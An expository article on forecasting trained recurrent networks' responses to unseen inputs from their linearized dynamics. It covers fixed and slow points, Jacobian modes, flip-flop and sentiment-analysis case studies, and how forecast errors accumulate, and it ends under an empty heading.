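# Predicting how recurrent networks respond to unseen inputs from their linearized dynamics

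## Recurrent networks, fixed points and what counts as an unseen input

A recurrent neural network is an artificial neural network with feedback connections. It processes a sequence one step at a time, combining each new input with its activity from the previous step. The activities of all its units at one moment make up its hidden state. Engineers have trained such networks on text and speech, and neuroscientists train them on laboratory tasks as models of how a brain circuit might do the same tasks. Training specifies what the network should output but not how it should compute it, so a network can perform a task almost perfectly without anyone knowing how it works.

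One way to understand a trained recurrent network comes from dynamical systems theory. Researchers look for hidden states where the activity comes to rest, approximate the network near each one with a linear system, and try to infer the mechanism from these approximations. In *Opening the Black Box*, Sussillo and Barak developed a practical way to do this for large trained networks. Besides describing the runs used to build it, the resulting account should predict how the network responds to new inputs. To judge these predictions, we need to know exactly which data went into the account.

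### The update and the readout

Write x(t) for the input at step t and h(t) for the hidden state. The network applies the same function F at every step:

h(t) = F(h(t−1), x(t))

After training, F no longer changes. *The Forward-Backward Disconnect* (Al Mubasher and Awad, 2026) defines a state as the variables that, together with the present input, are enough to determine the system's future. Two different histories that end in the same hidden state therefore have the same future, given the same later inputs. The output is usually a weighted sum of the unit activities plus a constant, y(t) = w·h(t) + b, called the readout.

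A small recent example is the 64-unit network in *Traversing the solution space of neural networks with Hessian Null Space Continuation* (2026). Its update is h(t) = tanh(A·x(t) + W·h(t−1) + c), where A and W are weight matrices, c is a constant vector and tanh keeps each unit's activity between −1 and 1. Because of the tanh, the network's response to two inputs together generally differs from the sum of its responses to each. Without it, the network would be linear, and its response to a new input could be predicted by matrix multiplication. Gated designs such as the GRU and the LSTM have a more elaborate F, but the equation has the same form.

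### Places where activity comes to rest

The hidden state can be thought of as a position in a space with one axis per unit. While the input stays constant, F maps each position to the next, and a fixed point is a position that F maps to itself.

*Interpretability of the Intent Detection Problem* (2026) classifies fixed points by what happens after a small disturbance. If the state returns, the point is stable and is called an attractor. If the state moves away, the point is unstable. At a saddle, the state returns when disturbed in some directions and moves away when disturbed in others. A saddle is like a mountain pass, where a marble released near the ridge rolls down towards the pass and then into one of the valleys on either side. Sussillo and Barak point out that a saddle with a single unstable direction can draw in states from a large volume of the space and then send them to two different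 attractors.

The pass lies on the separatrix, the boundary between the two valleys. *Finding separatrices of dynamical flows with Deep Koopman Eigenfunctions* (2025) locates points on such boundaries in a three-unit network with four stable memories. It picks a state between two memories, runs the network to see which memory the state settles into, and repeats this on the half of the interval that contains the boundary.

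A line attractor is more like a level gutter. The marble rolls down the sides but stays wherever someone puts it along the length, so its position along the gutter can store a running total. Trained networks only approximate this, as if the gutter tilted slightly. They have slow points, which are states that the update changes so little that they count as fixed for the duration of the task. Sussillo and Barak trained a 100-unit network to output the average of the last two input pulses and found a sheet of slow points in it. States on the sheet held steady over a trial of about 30 seconds, but drifted along it when the network ran for 1,000 seconds.

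### Searching for the points

Running a network until it settles will usually turn up attractors, and running it backwards will turn up points that repel in every direction. Neither finds saddles. Sussillo and Barak's solution was to minimise a measure of speed. In discrete steps it reads

q(h) = ½ ‖F(h, x) − h‖²

or half the squared distance that the state moves in one update. It is zero at fixed points and nowhere else, and it is small at slow points. An optimiser adjusts h, leaving the weights alone, until q stops falling or drops below a chosen threshold.

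The speed function has many local minima, so the result depends on where the optimiser starts. Researchers therefore start it from many states, nearly always taken from the network's own activity. Sussillo and Barak drove a 1,000-unit memory network through every transition between its memories, drew 600 states at random from the resulting trajectories, and obtained 26 distinct fixed points. Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues (2019), in *Reverse engineering recurrent networks for sentiment classification reveals line attractor dynamics*, also started from states the network visits and found about 500 approximate fixed points in each network they had trained to classify reviews as positive or negative. The practice has changed little since. *Association-sensory spatiotemporal hierarchy and functional gradient-regularised recurrent neural network* (2025) samples 1,000 states from each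 of two memory periods in a trial and computes eigenvalues at the 100 slowest points that result.

Familiar inputs affect the search for fixed points through its starting states. The fixed points depend only on F, but the choice of inputs affects which ones the search finds. The search may miss a fixed point in a region that no familiar input leads to, and an unfamiliar input may lead the network straight there.

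Inputs also matter because the fixed points of F are defined only for a constant x. Researchers usually set the time-varying inputs to zero and leave the steady ones on. Sussillo and Barak also trained a network to produce sine waves at 51 frequencies, each set by its own steady input, and the fixed points they found for these inputs did not exist when the input was off. Fixed points found with one steady input therefore need not exist with another.

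### Jacobians, modes and time constants

If the state is displaced from a fixed point p by a small vector d, the displacement one step later is approximately J·d, where J is the recurrent Jacobian. This is a table whose entry in row i and column j gives the rate at which unit i's next activity changes with unit j's present activity. The input Jacobian is the corresponding table for the inputs, and the forecasting formula is built from both.

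For a network of 1,000 units J has a million entries, which is no easier to read than the weights. Its eigenvectors are easier. Along an eigenvector direction, or mode, J does nothing except multiply the displacement by a number λ, the eigenvalue. After t steps the displacement along that mode is λ^t times its original size. (Eigenvalues may be complex, in which case the displacement rotates as it grows or shrinks.) Matching the size |λ|^t with the exponential decay e^(−t/τ) gives the time constant

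τ = 1/|ln|λ||

which is the number of steps a decaying mode takes to fall to about 37% of its size. An eigenvalue of 0.5 gives a time constant of 1.4 steps, 0.9 gives 9.5, and 0.99 gives about 100.

At an attractor (the bowl), every |λ| is below 1. At a saddle (the pass), a few are above 1. A point on a line attractor has one eigenvalue very close to 1, whose mode points along the line, and the others are well below 1. In a sentiment network trained on Yelp reviews, Maheswaranathan and colleagues found that the slowest mode lasts around 1,000 words and two others last around 100. The average review has about 175 words, so only a handful of modes can carry information from the start of a review to its end.

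Each mode also has a left eigenvector, which determines how much of a displacement goes into that mode. *Context-dependent computation by recurrent dynamics in prefrontal cortex* (Mante, Sussillo and colleagues, 2013) calls the slowest mode's left eigenvector the selection vector because it determines how much of each input the network stores. This vector can point in a different direction from the line along which the network stores the input.

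### How far the approximation reaches

All of this holds only near p, and Sussillo and Barak put conditions on "near". They work in continuous time, where F gives the velocity of the state and is zero at a fixed point. Expanding the velocity around a candidate point p gives

F(p + d) = F(p) + F′(p)d + ½ d F″(p) d + …

that is, a constant term, a linear term, a quadratic term and smaller corrections. For the linear term to dominate, it must exceed each of its neighbours:

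|F′(p)d| > |F(p)|

|F′(p)d| > |½ d F″(p) d|

In one dimension, let the velocity at displacement d from the point be c + s·d + k·d². The linear term exceeds the constant in magnitude when |d| is larger than |c/s|, and exceeds the quadratic term when |d| is smaller than |s/k|. At a true fixed point c is zero, so the linear term always dominates in some region around the point. Around a slow point the usable region is a ring, because the leftover drift c outweighs the linear term close to the point. Sussillo and Barak found this drift negligible on the time scale of their tasks.

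The speed function q bears only on the first inequality. A tiny q shows that the network is nearly at rest at that point, but not how far from the point the linear description holds. That depends on the curvature of F and on the size of the displacement, which in turn depends on the input. The inequalities are also weaker than an error bound. In the sine-wave network, whose trajectories run far from any fixed point, Sussillo and Barak checked that the linear term was at least twice the quadratic term throughout. This is good support for using the linear approximation there, but the neglected quadratic term could still be up to half the size of the linear term.

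Linearization also has some theoretical support. *Reverse engineering recurrent neural networks with Jacobian switching linear dynamical systems* (2021) cites the Hartman–Grobman theorem, which states that a nonlinear system behaves qualitatively like its linearization near a hyperbolic fixed point, meaning one with no exactly neutral mode. The points of an ideal line attractor have a neutral mode by definition, so the theorem does not cover the case that matters most for storing running totals. The paper notes that this has caused no major problems in practice.

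### Two tasks

Most of the evidence comes from two tasks, both simple enough that the correct output for any input is known.

The 3-bit flip-flop is a memory task with three input channels and three outputs. The inputs are silent except for occasional pulses of +1 or −1. Each output must hold the sign of the last pulse on its own channel and ignore the other two channels, so the network has eight combinations to store. Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues (2019), in *Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks*, used trials of 100 steps with a 5% chance of a pulse per step. *Traversing the solution space of neural networks with Hessian Null Space Continuation* uses trials of the same length but a 30% chance. A rapid burst of pulses would therefore be rare for a network from the first paper and routine for one from the second, even though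 both perform the 3-bit flip-flop.

Trained networks typically store the eight combinations as eight attractors at the corners of a distorted cube, with saddles in between. The task determines the attractors but constrains the saddles much less, and networks that store the same memories can evidently differ in the saddles between them. Of Sussillo and Barak's 26 fixed points, 8 were memories, 2 had four unstable directions and no obvious use, and 16 were ordinary saddles. A cube has only 12 edges, and some pairs of memories had more than one saddle between them. In *From Redundancy to Minimality* (2026), piecewise-linear networks trained on the 3-bit task recovered between 24% and 41% of the saddles expected from a regular grid, depending on the training procedure.

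The context-dependent integration task comes from Mante and colleagues, who trained monkeys to judge either the motion or the colour of a cloud of dots and then trained a network on an analogous problem. The network receives two noisy input streams and a steady context cue that marks one stream as relevant. In the version that Maheswaranathan and colleagues used to compare architectures, the network must output the running sum of the cued stream over 30 steps. Mante and colleagues required only a choice, +1 or −1, at the end. Their network's line attractors reflect this difference. Each has a stable point at each end, one per choice, so the stored total cannot grow without limit.

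The standard solution has two line attractors, one for each cue. The two never exist at the same time, because switching the cue changes the steady input and therefore all the fixed points. Qian and Pehlevan (2025), in *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks*, trained 40 ordinary networks on the task, from ten random seeds at each of four initial weight scales, and all of them found this solution. They also trained networks under a penalty for resembling the ordinary ones, and those networks solved the task with oscillating activity instead of using fixed points to hold the sum. A fixed-point description therefore needs to be established for each network, even on a task where it nearly always applies.

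### What goes into an account, and what stays out

A linearized account consists of the fixed and slow points, their Jacobians, and a rule for choosing which point to use at a given moment. It is built from the network's weights, one or more settings of the steady input, and a sample of visited states. An input is held out if it played no part in setting the weights, choosing the steady input, or generating the sampled states.

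An input can be absent from a network's training data but still be used to build the linearized account of the network. In *How recurrent networks implement contextual processing in sentiment analysis*, Maheswaranathan and Sussillo (2020) started their search for fixed points from 10,000 hidden states that a network visited while reading test reviews. The network had not been trained on those reviews, but the account already drew on them. A held-out input may also be just a fresh draw from the training distribution, and predicting the network's response to it is weaker evidence for the account than predicting its response to a kind of input absent from its training.

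Three departures from the familiar inputs matter most. Pulses that are larger, smaller or closer together than before change how far the state lies from the nearest fixed point, and so whether the second inequality still holds. Longer integration windows do not change the displacements at first, but they give small errors time to add up. A mode with an eigenvalue of 0.999, for example, keeps 97% of its content over 30 steps but only 74% over 300. Mixed contexts, such as both cues half on, alter the steady input. Neither of the two familiar line attractors is guaranteed to exist under such a cue, and the account contains no fixed points for that condition until someone repeats the search.

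## How a linearized account forecasts the network's response

When a network at rest at a fixed point p receives a sequence of inputs, two matrices are enough to estimate its state n steps later without running the network, provided the state stays near p. Forecasting is difficult mostly because the state usually moves away from p.

### The formula at one fixed point

Write d(t) for the displacement of the state from p, J for the recurrent Jacobian at p and B for the input Jacobian. Let x(t) be the input, measured from the steady value for which p is a fixed point (usually zero). Expanding the update F to first order in both the state and the input gives

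d(t) ≈ J·d(t−1) + B·x(t)

There is no constant term, because F leaves p where it is. Every input adds a kick B·x(t), and J transforms whatever displacement earlier kicks have left behind. Two steps from rest the displacement is J·B·x(1) + B·x(2). After three steps it is J²·B·x(1) + J·B·x(2) + B·x(3), and after n steps

d(n) ≈ Σ Jᵏ·B·x(n−k), summed over k = 0, 1, …, n−1

where k is the number of steps since an input arrived. (A network that starts away from p, at displacement d(0), has the extra term Jⁿ·d(0).) Maheswaranathan and colleagues derived the forecast in this form for their sentiment networks, with zero as the steady input. They also tried the average word vector, which lies so close to zero that the results came out the same.

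In this forecast, the contributions of different inputs add. Doubling an input doubles its contribution, and moving it in time changes only k. A nonlinear network may not behave this way, so each property is worth testing with pulses of new sizes and timings.

The powers of J become readable in terms of its modes. Factor J as R·Λ·L, where the columns of R are the modes rₐ, the diagonal matrix Λ holds their eigenvalues λₐ, and the rows of L = R⁻¹ are the left eigenvectors ℓₐ. Since L·R is the identity matrix, Jᵏ equals R·Λᵏ·L. One input x that arrived k steps ago therefore changes the output y = w·h + b by

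Σ λₐᵏ · (w·rₐ) · (ℓₐ·B·x), summed over the modes a

The factor ℓₐ·B·x is how much of the kick enters mode a, λₐᵏ is the fraction that remains after k steps, and w·rₐ is the readout's weight on that mode. The mode matters only if all three are sizeable. An input can move the state a long way and leave almost no trace ten steps later if its kick goes almost entirely into fast-decaying modes. It can also leave a lasting trace that does not affect the readout.

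In the sentiment networks, a single mode accounts for most of the predicted response. Maheswaranathan and colleagues took 100 positive, 100 negative and 100 neutral words, sorted by the weights of a simple word-counting classifier, and computed ℓ₁·B·x for the slowest mode. At fixed points all along the line attractor, the values were near zero for neutral words and large, with opposite signs, for positive and negative words. Because λ₁ is close to 1, the factor λ₁ᵏ hardly changes over a review, so the forecast reduces to a running total of word scores.

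### An example with two modes

Suppose that J has one slow mode with eigenvalue 0.99 and one fast mode with eigenvalue 0.5. A pulse contributes 0.2 to the output through the slow mode and 0.8 through the fast one. The forecast k steps later is

y(k) = 0.2 × 0.99ᵏ + 0.8 × 0.5ᵏ

| Steps since the pulse | Slow mode | Fast mode | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.200 | 0.800 | 1.000 |
| 5 | 0.190 | 0.025 | 0.215 |
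| 50 | 0.121 | 0.000 | 0.121 |

The fast mode supplies most of the immediate response and almost none of the memory. If the two contributions were swapped, with 0.8 from the slow mode and 0.2 from the fast mode, the immediate response would still be 1.0, but the output after 50 steps would be 0.484. Predicting how much the network will remember therefore requires the eigenvectors, not just the immediate response.

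Once these four numbers are known, forecasts for new timings take very little computation. If a single pulse arrives 20 steps before the readout, the output should be 0.164. If one pulse arrives 50 steps before the readout and an identical one arrives 5 steps before it, the output should be 0.121 + 0.215 = 0.336. If the earlier pulse is negative, the output should be 0.215 − 0.121 = 0.094.

At a slow point, the forecast must also include the leftover drift, a small vector c, at every step. In a mode with eigenvalue 0.99, a constant drift builds up to 100 times its size, and in a mode with eigenvalue exactly 1 it grows without limit. Sussillo and Barak included the drift in their calculations. Maheswaranathan and colleagues left it out, which should introduce little error over a review of average length, because their threshold for accepting a point allows a typical change of at most about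 0.0001 per unit per step.

### Choosing the point

A linear system whose modes all decay has exactly one resting state, so no single linearization can describe the 3-bit flip-flop, which needs eight. More generally, Marraffa, Krause and colleagues (2025) state in *Data-Driven Reduced Modeling of Recurrent Neural Networks* that the region where a linearization around a hyperbolic fixed point holds cannot contain a second isolated fixed point or a closed orbit. The problem is milder on a line attractor, because neighbouring points have similar Jacobians. But the state is meant to move along the line, and if it moves far enough, the linearization around any one point no longer holds.

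A linearized account of most task-trained networks needs many points to linearize around and a rule for switching between them, but some networks need only one linear system. *Reverse engineering recurrent neural networks with Jacobian switching linear dynamical systems*, by Jimmy Smith, Scott Linderman and David Sussillo, includes one such network, which generates firing rates for 202 neurons recorded while a monkey made reaching movements. The same linear system approximated this network at every step of every trial.

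At each step, one usually finds the fixed or slow point closest to the current state, using the Euclidean distance between vectors of unit activities. One then measures the state's displacement from that point, applies the point's Jacobians, and repeats the search from the new state.

This is convenient, but the nearest point may not give the best linear approximation. Euclidean distance weights all directions equally, while F may curve much more sharply in some directions than in others. A tiny change in a state halfway between two points also switches the forecast from one point's Jacobian to the other's. Smith and colleagues attribute the ambiguity about which point to use to the search itself, which returns a collection of points but doesn't connect them to the rest of the state space.

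Networks built from piecewise-linear units avoid the problem. In the networks of *From Redundancy to Minimality*, a few units output zero for negative values and pass positive values unchanged, and all the other units are linear. The state space is divided into regions according to which of these few units are active, and within each region the update is exactly a matrix multiplication plus a constant. Each state belongs to one region, so there is no linearization point to choose and no approximation error. Each region also has at most one isolated fixed point, which can be found by solving one linear equation. Many regions have none because the solution falls outside the region, but some of these empty regions may still be necessary for moving from one memory to another. The nearest-point rule works poorly in empty regions because it assigns a state there the Jacobian of a different region.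 Smooth networks have no such borders, but a state moving between two memories can be just as far from any point in the linearized account.

One could also expand F around the current state, which makes the displacement zero and leaves the input as the only source of error. *A Control-Theoretic Approximation to Predictive Coding Dynamics* (Fayyazi, Daruwalla and Javadzadeh, 2026) provides evidence that this helps, though in a different kind of model. It studied layered networks whose activity settles so as to reduce mismatches between layers, and replaced part of their dynamics with feedback linearized at a fixed point. The approximation got worse as the output was pushed further from that point, and recomputing the linearization along the way reduced the error. But a forecast that needs a new Jacobian at every state amounts to running the network. A linearized account is useful as an explanation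 because a fairly small set of points covers everything the network does.

### How one-step errors add up

A one-step forecast starts from the network's true state at every step, while a free-running forecast starts from its own previous output, so its errors carry forward. The free-running forecast also uses the linearization point nearest to its predicted state, which may already be wrong.

Let G be the linearized update, including the rule for choosing points, and let e(n) be the difference between the free-running forecast g(n) and the true state h(n). Then

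e(n+1) = [G(g(n)) − F(g(n))] + [F(g(n)) − F(h(n))]

The left bracket is the fresh error of this step. The right bracket is the old error, as the network's own dynamics carry it forward. If the fresh error never exceeds ε, and F never stretches the distance between two states by more than a factor S, then a forecast that starts from the correct state satisfies

|e(n)| ≤ ε·(1 + S + S² + … + Sⁿ⁻¹)

*Flow marching for a generative PDE foundation model* (2025) derives the same bound for networks that simulate physical systems. With S = 0.5, the total error never exceeds 2ε, however long the run. After 100 steps, it can reach 100ε with S = 1 and about 2,600ε with S = 1.05. *Small Models, Strong Priors* (2026) finds the same threshold. Errors grow at most linearly with the number of steps if S is 1 or less, but the bound grows geometrically if S is larger, no matter how accurate each step is.

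The bound uses the worst direction at every step, so real errors are usually smaller. *Analysis of Error Propagation in Autoencoder-Based Reduced-Order Neural Ordinary Differential Equations* (2026) breaks the final error into a sum of the one-step errors, any error in the starting state, and a nonlinear correction. Each one-step or starting error is multiplied by the Jacobians of all the steps that remain. Apart from the correction, this is the forecasting formula with errors in place of inputs.

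A forecast's errors therefore last about as long as the network's memory of its inputs. An error along a fast mode disappears within a few steps, but an error along a line attractor persists. This makes integration tasks the hardest case for a free-running forecast that stays near the points it is linearized around. In the flip-flop task, the attractors shrink small errors to zero, so the forecast can be rough for many steps and still end in the right state. Near a saddle, however, the unstable mode amplifies the error. If the forecast ends up on the wrong side of the saddle, it settles in the wrong memory and stays there until another pulse arrives on that channel.

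A first-order reconstruction of the prediction error also explains a smaller share of that error as the forecast gets longer. *Beyond One-Step Accuracy* (2026) found this in a study of planning from images, by comparing the reconstruction with a learned predictor's actual free-running error.

One-step and free-running error can rank two models in opposite orders. *Do Neural PDE Solvers Learn the Right Dynamics?* (2026) compared two versions of a network against a reference simulation. From almost all starting states, the version with the larger accumulated local error had the smaller free-running error. This can happen because a new error can partly cancel the error carried over from earlier steps. A low error on one measure therefore does not guarantee a low error on the other.

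### Replacing a network with 2,000 linear systems

Sussillo and Barak ran an early test of a free-running forecast on their 100-unit moving-average network. The network receives one-second input pulses with values between −1 and 1, spaced 5 to 30 seconds apart, and has to hold the two most recent values. When a new pulse arrives, the network has to move the old "latest" value into the "previous" position and store the new value as the latest.

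The account uses 2,000 points from the network's sheet of slow points. These points have q just below 10⁻¹⁰, because a stricter threshold on speed would have given better linear systems but left parts of the sheet uncovered.

Each trial began at one of the slow points with a pulse of random value. Because the input was strong, Sussillo and Barak ran the full network for the one second of the pulse. From the resulting state, they ran both the network and the linear systems for 20 seconds. At every time step, they used the linear system for the slow point closest to the simulation's current state, with no correction from the network. They then used a linear decoder to read the two stored values from both final states and compared them. The mean squared error was 0.0067 for the new pulse and 0.074 for the older value that had to change position.

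The square roots of these errors give typical misses of about 0.08 and 0.27. Always guessing zero for the new pulse would give a mean squared error of about 0.33, so the linear systems captured nearly all of the variation in that value. They did noticeably worse on the older pulse. The network performs the task with a mean squared error of about 10⁻⁷, so its inaccuracy explains almost none of the difference.

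Marraffa and colleagues object to linearizing around slow points, arguing that linear approximations are valid only around true fixed points and that the thresholds for accepting slow points are subjective. The objection is mathematically fair, since the theorems about linearization do not cover slow points. But the practical case for slow points is decent on a time scale of 20 seconds, because linear systems at 2,000 of them tracked a nonlinear network for that long, well enough to recover one of its stored values closely and the other roughly.

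This test of forecasting is narrower than it first appears, because the full network processed the pulse and the linear systems forecast only how the state settled afterward. The input Jacobian therefore played no part. Each trial also had only one pulse. In a longer trial, the error in one settled state would add to the starting error for the next. This task would limit the accumulated error because the network discards each value after two more pulses, but a network that keeps a running total would not have that limit.

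### The sentiment network, one word at a time and all at once

Maheswaranathan and colleagues tested both kinds of forecast on an LSTM trained on Yelp reviews. For the one-step test, they ran the network on many test reviews and computed the next state at each word twice, once with the full update and once with the linear formula at the fixed point nearest the true current state. The distance between the two results was typically around 10% of the size of the true next state.

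The 10% figure is relative to the size of the whole state, not the size of the change that the word caused. Without input, this network's state moves very little after a few steps, and neutral words barely move it either. A forecast that the state will stay where it is might therefore also score well on many words. Maheswaranathan and colleagues did not report such a baseline, so it is hard to tell how much of the word-by-word movement the linear formula gets right.

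When they let the linearized dynamics run freely for many steps, small errors accumulated and the trajectories diverged from the network's. They concluded that a single linearized version cannot in practice replace the LSTM. It also classified reviews much less accurately than the LSTM, though they give no figure.

A rough calculation makes this unsurprising. Suppose that a tenth of the one-step error, or 1% of the state's size, falls along the line attractor at each word. Over a 175-word review, these errors would add up to about 13% of the state's size if their signs were random, and 175% if they all pointed the same way. They probably point in a somewhat consistent direction, because the largest term the approximation neglects is quadratic. A quadratic term has the same sign for a displacement and its opposite, so a positive word and a negative word can cancel in the running total while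 their errors add.

The linearized LSTM failed because its particular linear systems were slightly wrong at every word, not because linear systems are too simple for the task. When Maheswaranathan and colleagues trained a linear model directly on the reviews, it scored only about 3% below the LSTM. Their word-counting classifier, which adds up a fixed weight for each word, reached 93.4% on Yelp against the LSTM's 95.1%. On a set of IMDB film reviews, it beat all four kinds of recurrent network that they trained.

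The trained linear model had an advantage over the linearized one. Training adjusted its parameters to get the total at the end of each review right, so errors on individual words could offset one another. The linearized model's Jacobians instead came directly from the LSTM's weights, which is why they can serve as evidence about how the LSTM works. The trained linear model's high accuracy shows that the task is nearly linear, but not that the LSTM solves it by computing the same sum.

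So the one-step test supports the general outline of the mechanism, in which words push the state along a line by amounts that depend on their sentiment. The test doesn't show that this description can be used to calculate where the state will be at the end of a review.

### A network trained to match its own linearization

Smith and colleagues set out to fix both the ambiguous choice of point and the build-up of error. They train an ordinary recurrent network alongside a Jacobian switching linear dynamical system, which keeps a separate state and updates it only by linear steps. At each step, a small auxiliary network computes an expansion point from this state, which replaces the search for the nearest fixed point. The switching system then updates its state using the recurrent network's Jacobians at that point.

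Training reduces four quantities at once: the task error of the recurrent network, the task error of the switching system, the distance between their two states, and how far the recurrent network's update moves each expansion point. Reducing the last one pushes the expansion points towards true fixed points, and Smith and colleagues gave it by far the largest weight. After training, the switching system can run a whole trial without using the recurrent network's state.

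Smith and colleagues tested the switching system on a 3-bit flip-flop with a 100-unit GRU, and on context-dependent integration with a 128-unit network without gates. Trials lasted 25 steps. For comparison, they trained ordinary networks on the same tasks, found their fixed points by the usual search, and linearized each network at the nearest fixed point. These linearizations diverged when they ran freely, so the researchers scored them only on one-step forecasts, while the switching system forecast entire held-out trials. The table gives the mean and standard deviation of the relative error, defined as in the sentiment study, over ten random initializations.

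| Task | Ordinary network, one-step forecast | Co-trained network, free-running forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 3-bit flip-flop | 0.290 ± 0.021 | 0.036 ± 0.004 |
| Context-dependent integration | 0.385 ± 0.038 | 0.0091 ± 0.0004 |

The switching system's prediction problem was harder, but its errors were 8 times smaller on the flip-flop task and about 42 times smaller on the integration task. Its error on the integration task was under 1% for an entire trial, which shows that a free-running linear forecast of a nonlinear network can be very accurate.

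The one-step errors in the middle column, 29% and 39%, are several times the sentiment network's 10%. The inputs probably explain part of this gap for the flip-flop. Each channel here is equally likely to receive −1, 0 or +1 at every step, so all three receive 0 together only about once in 27 steps. The network hardly ever has time to settle near a fixed point, and a linearization that works when pulses are rare can do poorly under these conditions.

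Smith and colleagues also made the inputs easier to linearize by giving each channel separate input lines for +1 and −1 pulses, where the original task uses one line for both. In their task the output has to change in the same step as the pulse. With a single line, a linear step must respond to +1 and −1 by equal and opposite amounts, but the correct response is to ignore one of them and flip the output for the other. Separate lines remove this conflict. The switching system's response is then linear within each memory, and it depends on what the network already holds because the Jacobians change from one memory to another. At each of the eight memories, the leading left eigenvectors and the readout respond almost only to the three pulses that would flip an output, so a repeated pulse has practically no effect.

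The table's two columns describe different networks, which complicates the comparison. Co-training changes the weights of the recurrent network as well as those of the auxiliary one, and on the flip-flop task it also changed the mechanism. The ordinary GRU had the familiar cube of attractors and saddles, whereas the co-trained GRU had eight marginally stable points, each typically with two or three eigenvalues within 0.025 of 1. A search with a looser threshold found more marginally stable points between the corners, where the saddles would have been. This arrangement also replaced the attractors and saddles when Smith and colleagues began co-training from the weights of an ordinary GRU that had already learned the task.

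The 3.6% error shows that one can train a flip-flop network whose behaviour a switching linear system forecasts well, but not that such a system can forecast an already trained flip-flop network. For an already trained network, the method produces a replacement that moves between memories differently. The replacement could respond differently to weak pulses or other unfamiliar inputs, even if the two networks agree on ordinary trials. A cleaner test would be to freeze the trained network, train only the auxiliary network that chooses expansion points, and then measure free-running error. This would separate the benefit of choosing better points from the benefit of a network that is easier to linearize.

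The objection is weaker for the integration task. The ordinary and co-trained networks both found essentially the standard solution, although the ordinary network's eigenvalues tended to have larger imaginary parts. Yet the ordinary network's one-step error was 39%. Two networks can thus have similar fixed points, and similar slopes of F at those points, but differ greatly in how well linearization forecasts them. The forecast also depends on how quickly the slopes change away from the fixed points. Co-training penalizes every departure from the linear forecast, so it probably made the slopes change more slowly.

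In *Small Models, Strong Priors*, training a model of a physical system on its own free runs lowered its free-running error within the length used in training, but made its one-step predictions somewhat less accurate. The switching system was likewise trained and tested on runs of 25 steps, so its low error doesn't show how accurate it would be over 250.

### Forecasts that keep some of the curvature

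Few papers so far report free-running errors for networks linearized after ordinary training. Marraffa and colleagues made a similar measurement using a nonlinear model. Near a fixed point, the slow modes span a line or a plane. Under suitable conditions on the eigenvalues, this line or plane continues into a curved surface that states on it never leave and that nearby states approach quickly. They fitted the surface, and a polynomial equation for motion along it, to simulated trajectories of three published networks, then ran the equation forward and compared the results with test trajectories.

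For a 100-unit network that performs the task of Mante and colleagues, a single equation in one variable was enough.

The normalized trajectory error was about 0.03 with the sensory input on and 0.05 with it off. Modeling a 256-unit network that remembers an angle took two variables and gave an error of about 0.1. In the example Marraffa and colleagues plot for the first network, the comparison starts only after the fast modes have died away. In the two-mode example, such a model forecasts the 0.121 at step 50 but leaves out most of the 1.0 at step 0.

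The third network produces sine waves at a frequency set by its input, and the reduced model forecasts the frequency much better than the trajectory. With the input set for 1.9 Hz, the model oscillated at 1.92 Hz and the network at 1.91 Hz, but the trajectory error was about 0.5. Two oscillations that differ by 0.01 Hz are half a cycle apart after 50 seconds, so a small frequency error can produce a large trajectory error. Sussillo and Barak had found something similar with plain linearization. In their sine-wave network, the unstable mode at each of 51 fixed points gave a frequency very close to the target. But the linear account cannot forecast the amplitude, because a linear system with an unstable mode spirals outwards forever, while the network's oscillation keeps a constant size. The polynomial model can forecast the amplitude because its nonlinear terms stop the growth.

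Marraffa and colleagues also found a case where adding up the input's pushes on the state would predict the wrong choice. They held the decision network's sensory input constant and examined which way it pushed the state along the slow curve. A weak positive input of 0.036 pushed the state towards the wrong choice, yet the network chose correctly. The input had also moved the unstable fixed point that separates the two choices, so the starting state now lay on the correct side of it. A forecast must therefore use the fixed points computed with the steady input present, just as it must for a context cue.

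## Pulses of new size, timing and spacing

In the additive formula, doubling a pulse's size doubles its effect, and the second of two pulses has the same effect as it would alone. Neither property can hold in a flip-flop network, where a pulse of +1 must flip a stored −1 and an identical pulse straight afterwards must change nothing. Predicting such a network's response requires working out where the state is when a pulse arrives and on which side of a boundary the pulse leaves it.

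Which pulses are new to a network depends on its training. *Learning reveals invisible structure in low-rank RNNs* (2026) describes a setup for the one-bit version of the task in which every pulse has size 1 and a random sign. A delay follows each pulse, and then a scored period lasts until the next one. The gaps between pulses are random. This training includes many timings but only one pulse size, and never two pulses closer together than the delay. Half-size pulses and more closely spaced pairs are therefore new to the network, while a full-size pulse at an unusual time often is not.

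### The boundary between two memories

Sussillo and Barak's 1,000-unit flip-flop network has 26 fixed points, 16 of which are saddles with one unstable direction. When they started the network slightly to either side of one of these saddles along that direction, its state moved to the memory on that side.

A saddle of this kind attracts along 999 of the 1,000 dimensions, so the states that converge to it form a 999-dimensional surface. This surface locally divides the space in two, as a line divides a plane. The network also has two fixed points with four unstable directions each. The states that converge to either of these form a surface with only 996 dimensions, which is too few to separate one memory from another.

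*Memorisation and forgetting in a learning Hopfield neural network* (2025) shows the same geometry in a Hopfield network, a classic model of memory whose stored patterns are attractors. In cross-sections of the state space, the saddles with one unstable direction lie exactly on the boundaries between memories. But a boundary need not contain a saddle point. *Detecting Invariant Manifolds in ReLU-Based RNNs* (2025) traces boundaries in piecewise-linear systems, some of which belong to an unstable cycle of three or four states. *Finding separatrices of dynamical flows with Deep Koopman Eigenfunctions* constructs a system with two stable oscillations, of amplitude 1 and 3, separated by an unstable one of amplitude 2. That system has no fixed points, so a method that linearizes around fixed points cannot be applied to it.

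To check that their network uses its saddles, Sussillo and Barak varied the pulse size in small steps from 0 to 1 for one transition, from the memory (−1, −1, −1) to (1, −1, −1). The task uses only full-size pulses, so the intermediate sizes were new to the network. As the pulse grew, the trajectory passed closer to the saddle before returning to the original memory, until at some size it crossed to the new one.

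The sweep over pulse sizes is a weaker test than it looks. A pulse of size 0 leaves the memory unchanged and a pulse of size 1 flips it, so some size in between must put the state on the boundary. Trajectories that start close to the boundary then run alongside it towards whatever attracts states within it, which here is a saddle. The sweep therefore identifies which saddle governs this transition, but it was almost certain to find one because saddles lie on the boundaries. Sussillo and Barak present the sweep as an illustration and do not forecast the size at which the memory flips.

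A linearized account does supply such a forecast. Close to a saddle s the boundary is nearly flat, and it consists of the states h for which ℓ·(h − s) = 0, where ℓ is the left eigenvector of the unstable mode. Suppose that a pulse of size a moves the state from a memory p to p + a·b. It then flips the memory when

a > ℓ·(s − p) / (ℓ·b)

Every term on the right-hand side is available before anyone tries a new pulse. The forecast can be wrong if the boundary curves between the saddle and the point where the pulse pushes the state across it, or if the pulse doesn't move the state in proportion to its size.

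### How far a pulse has to push

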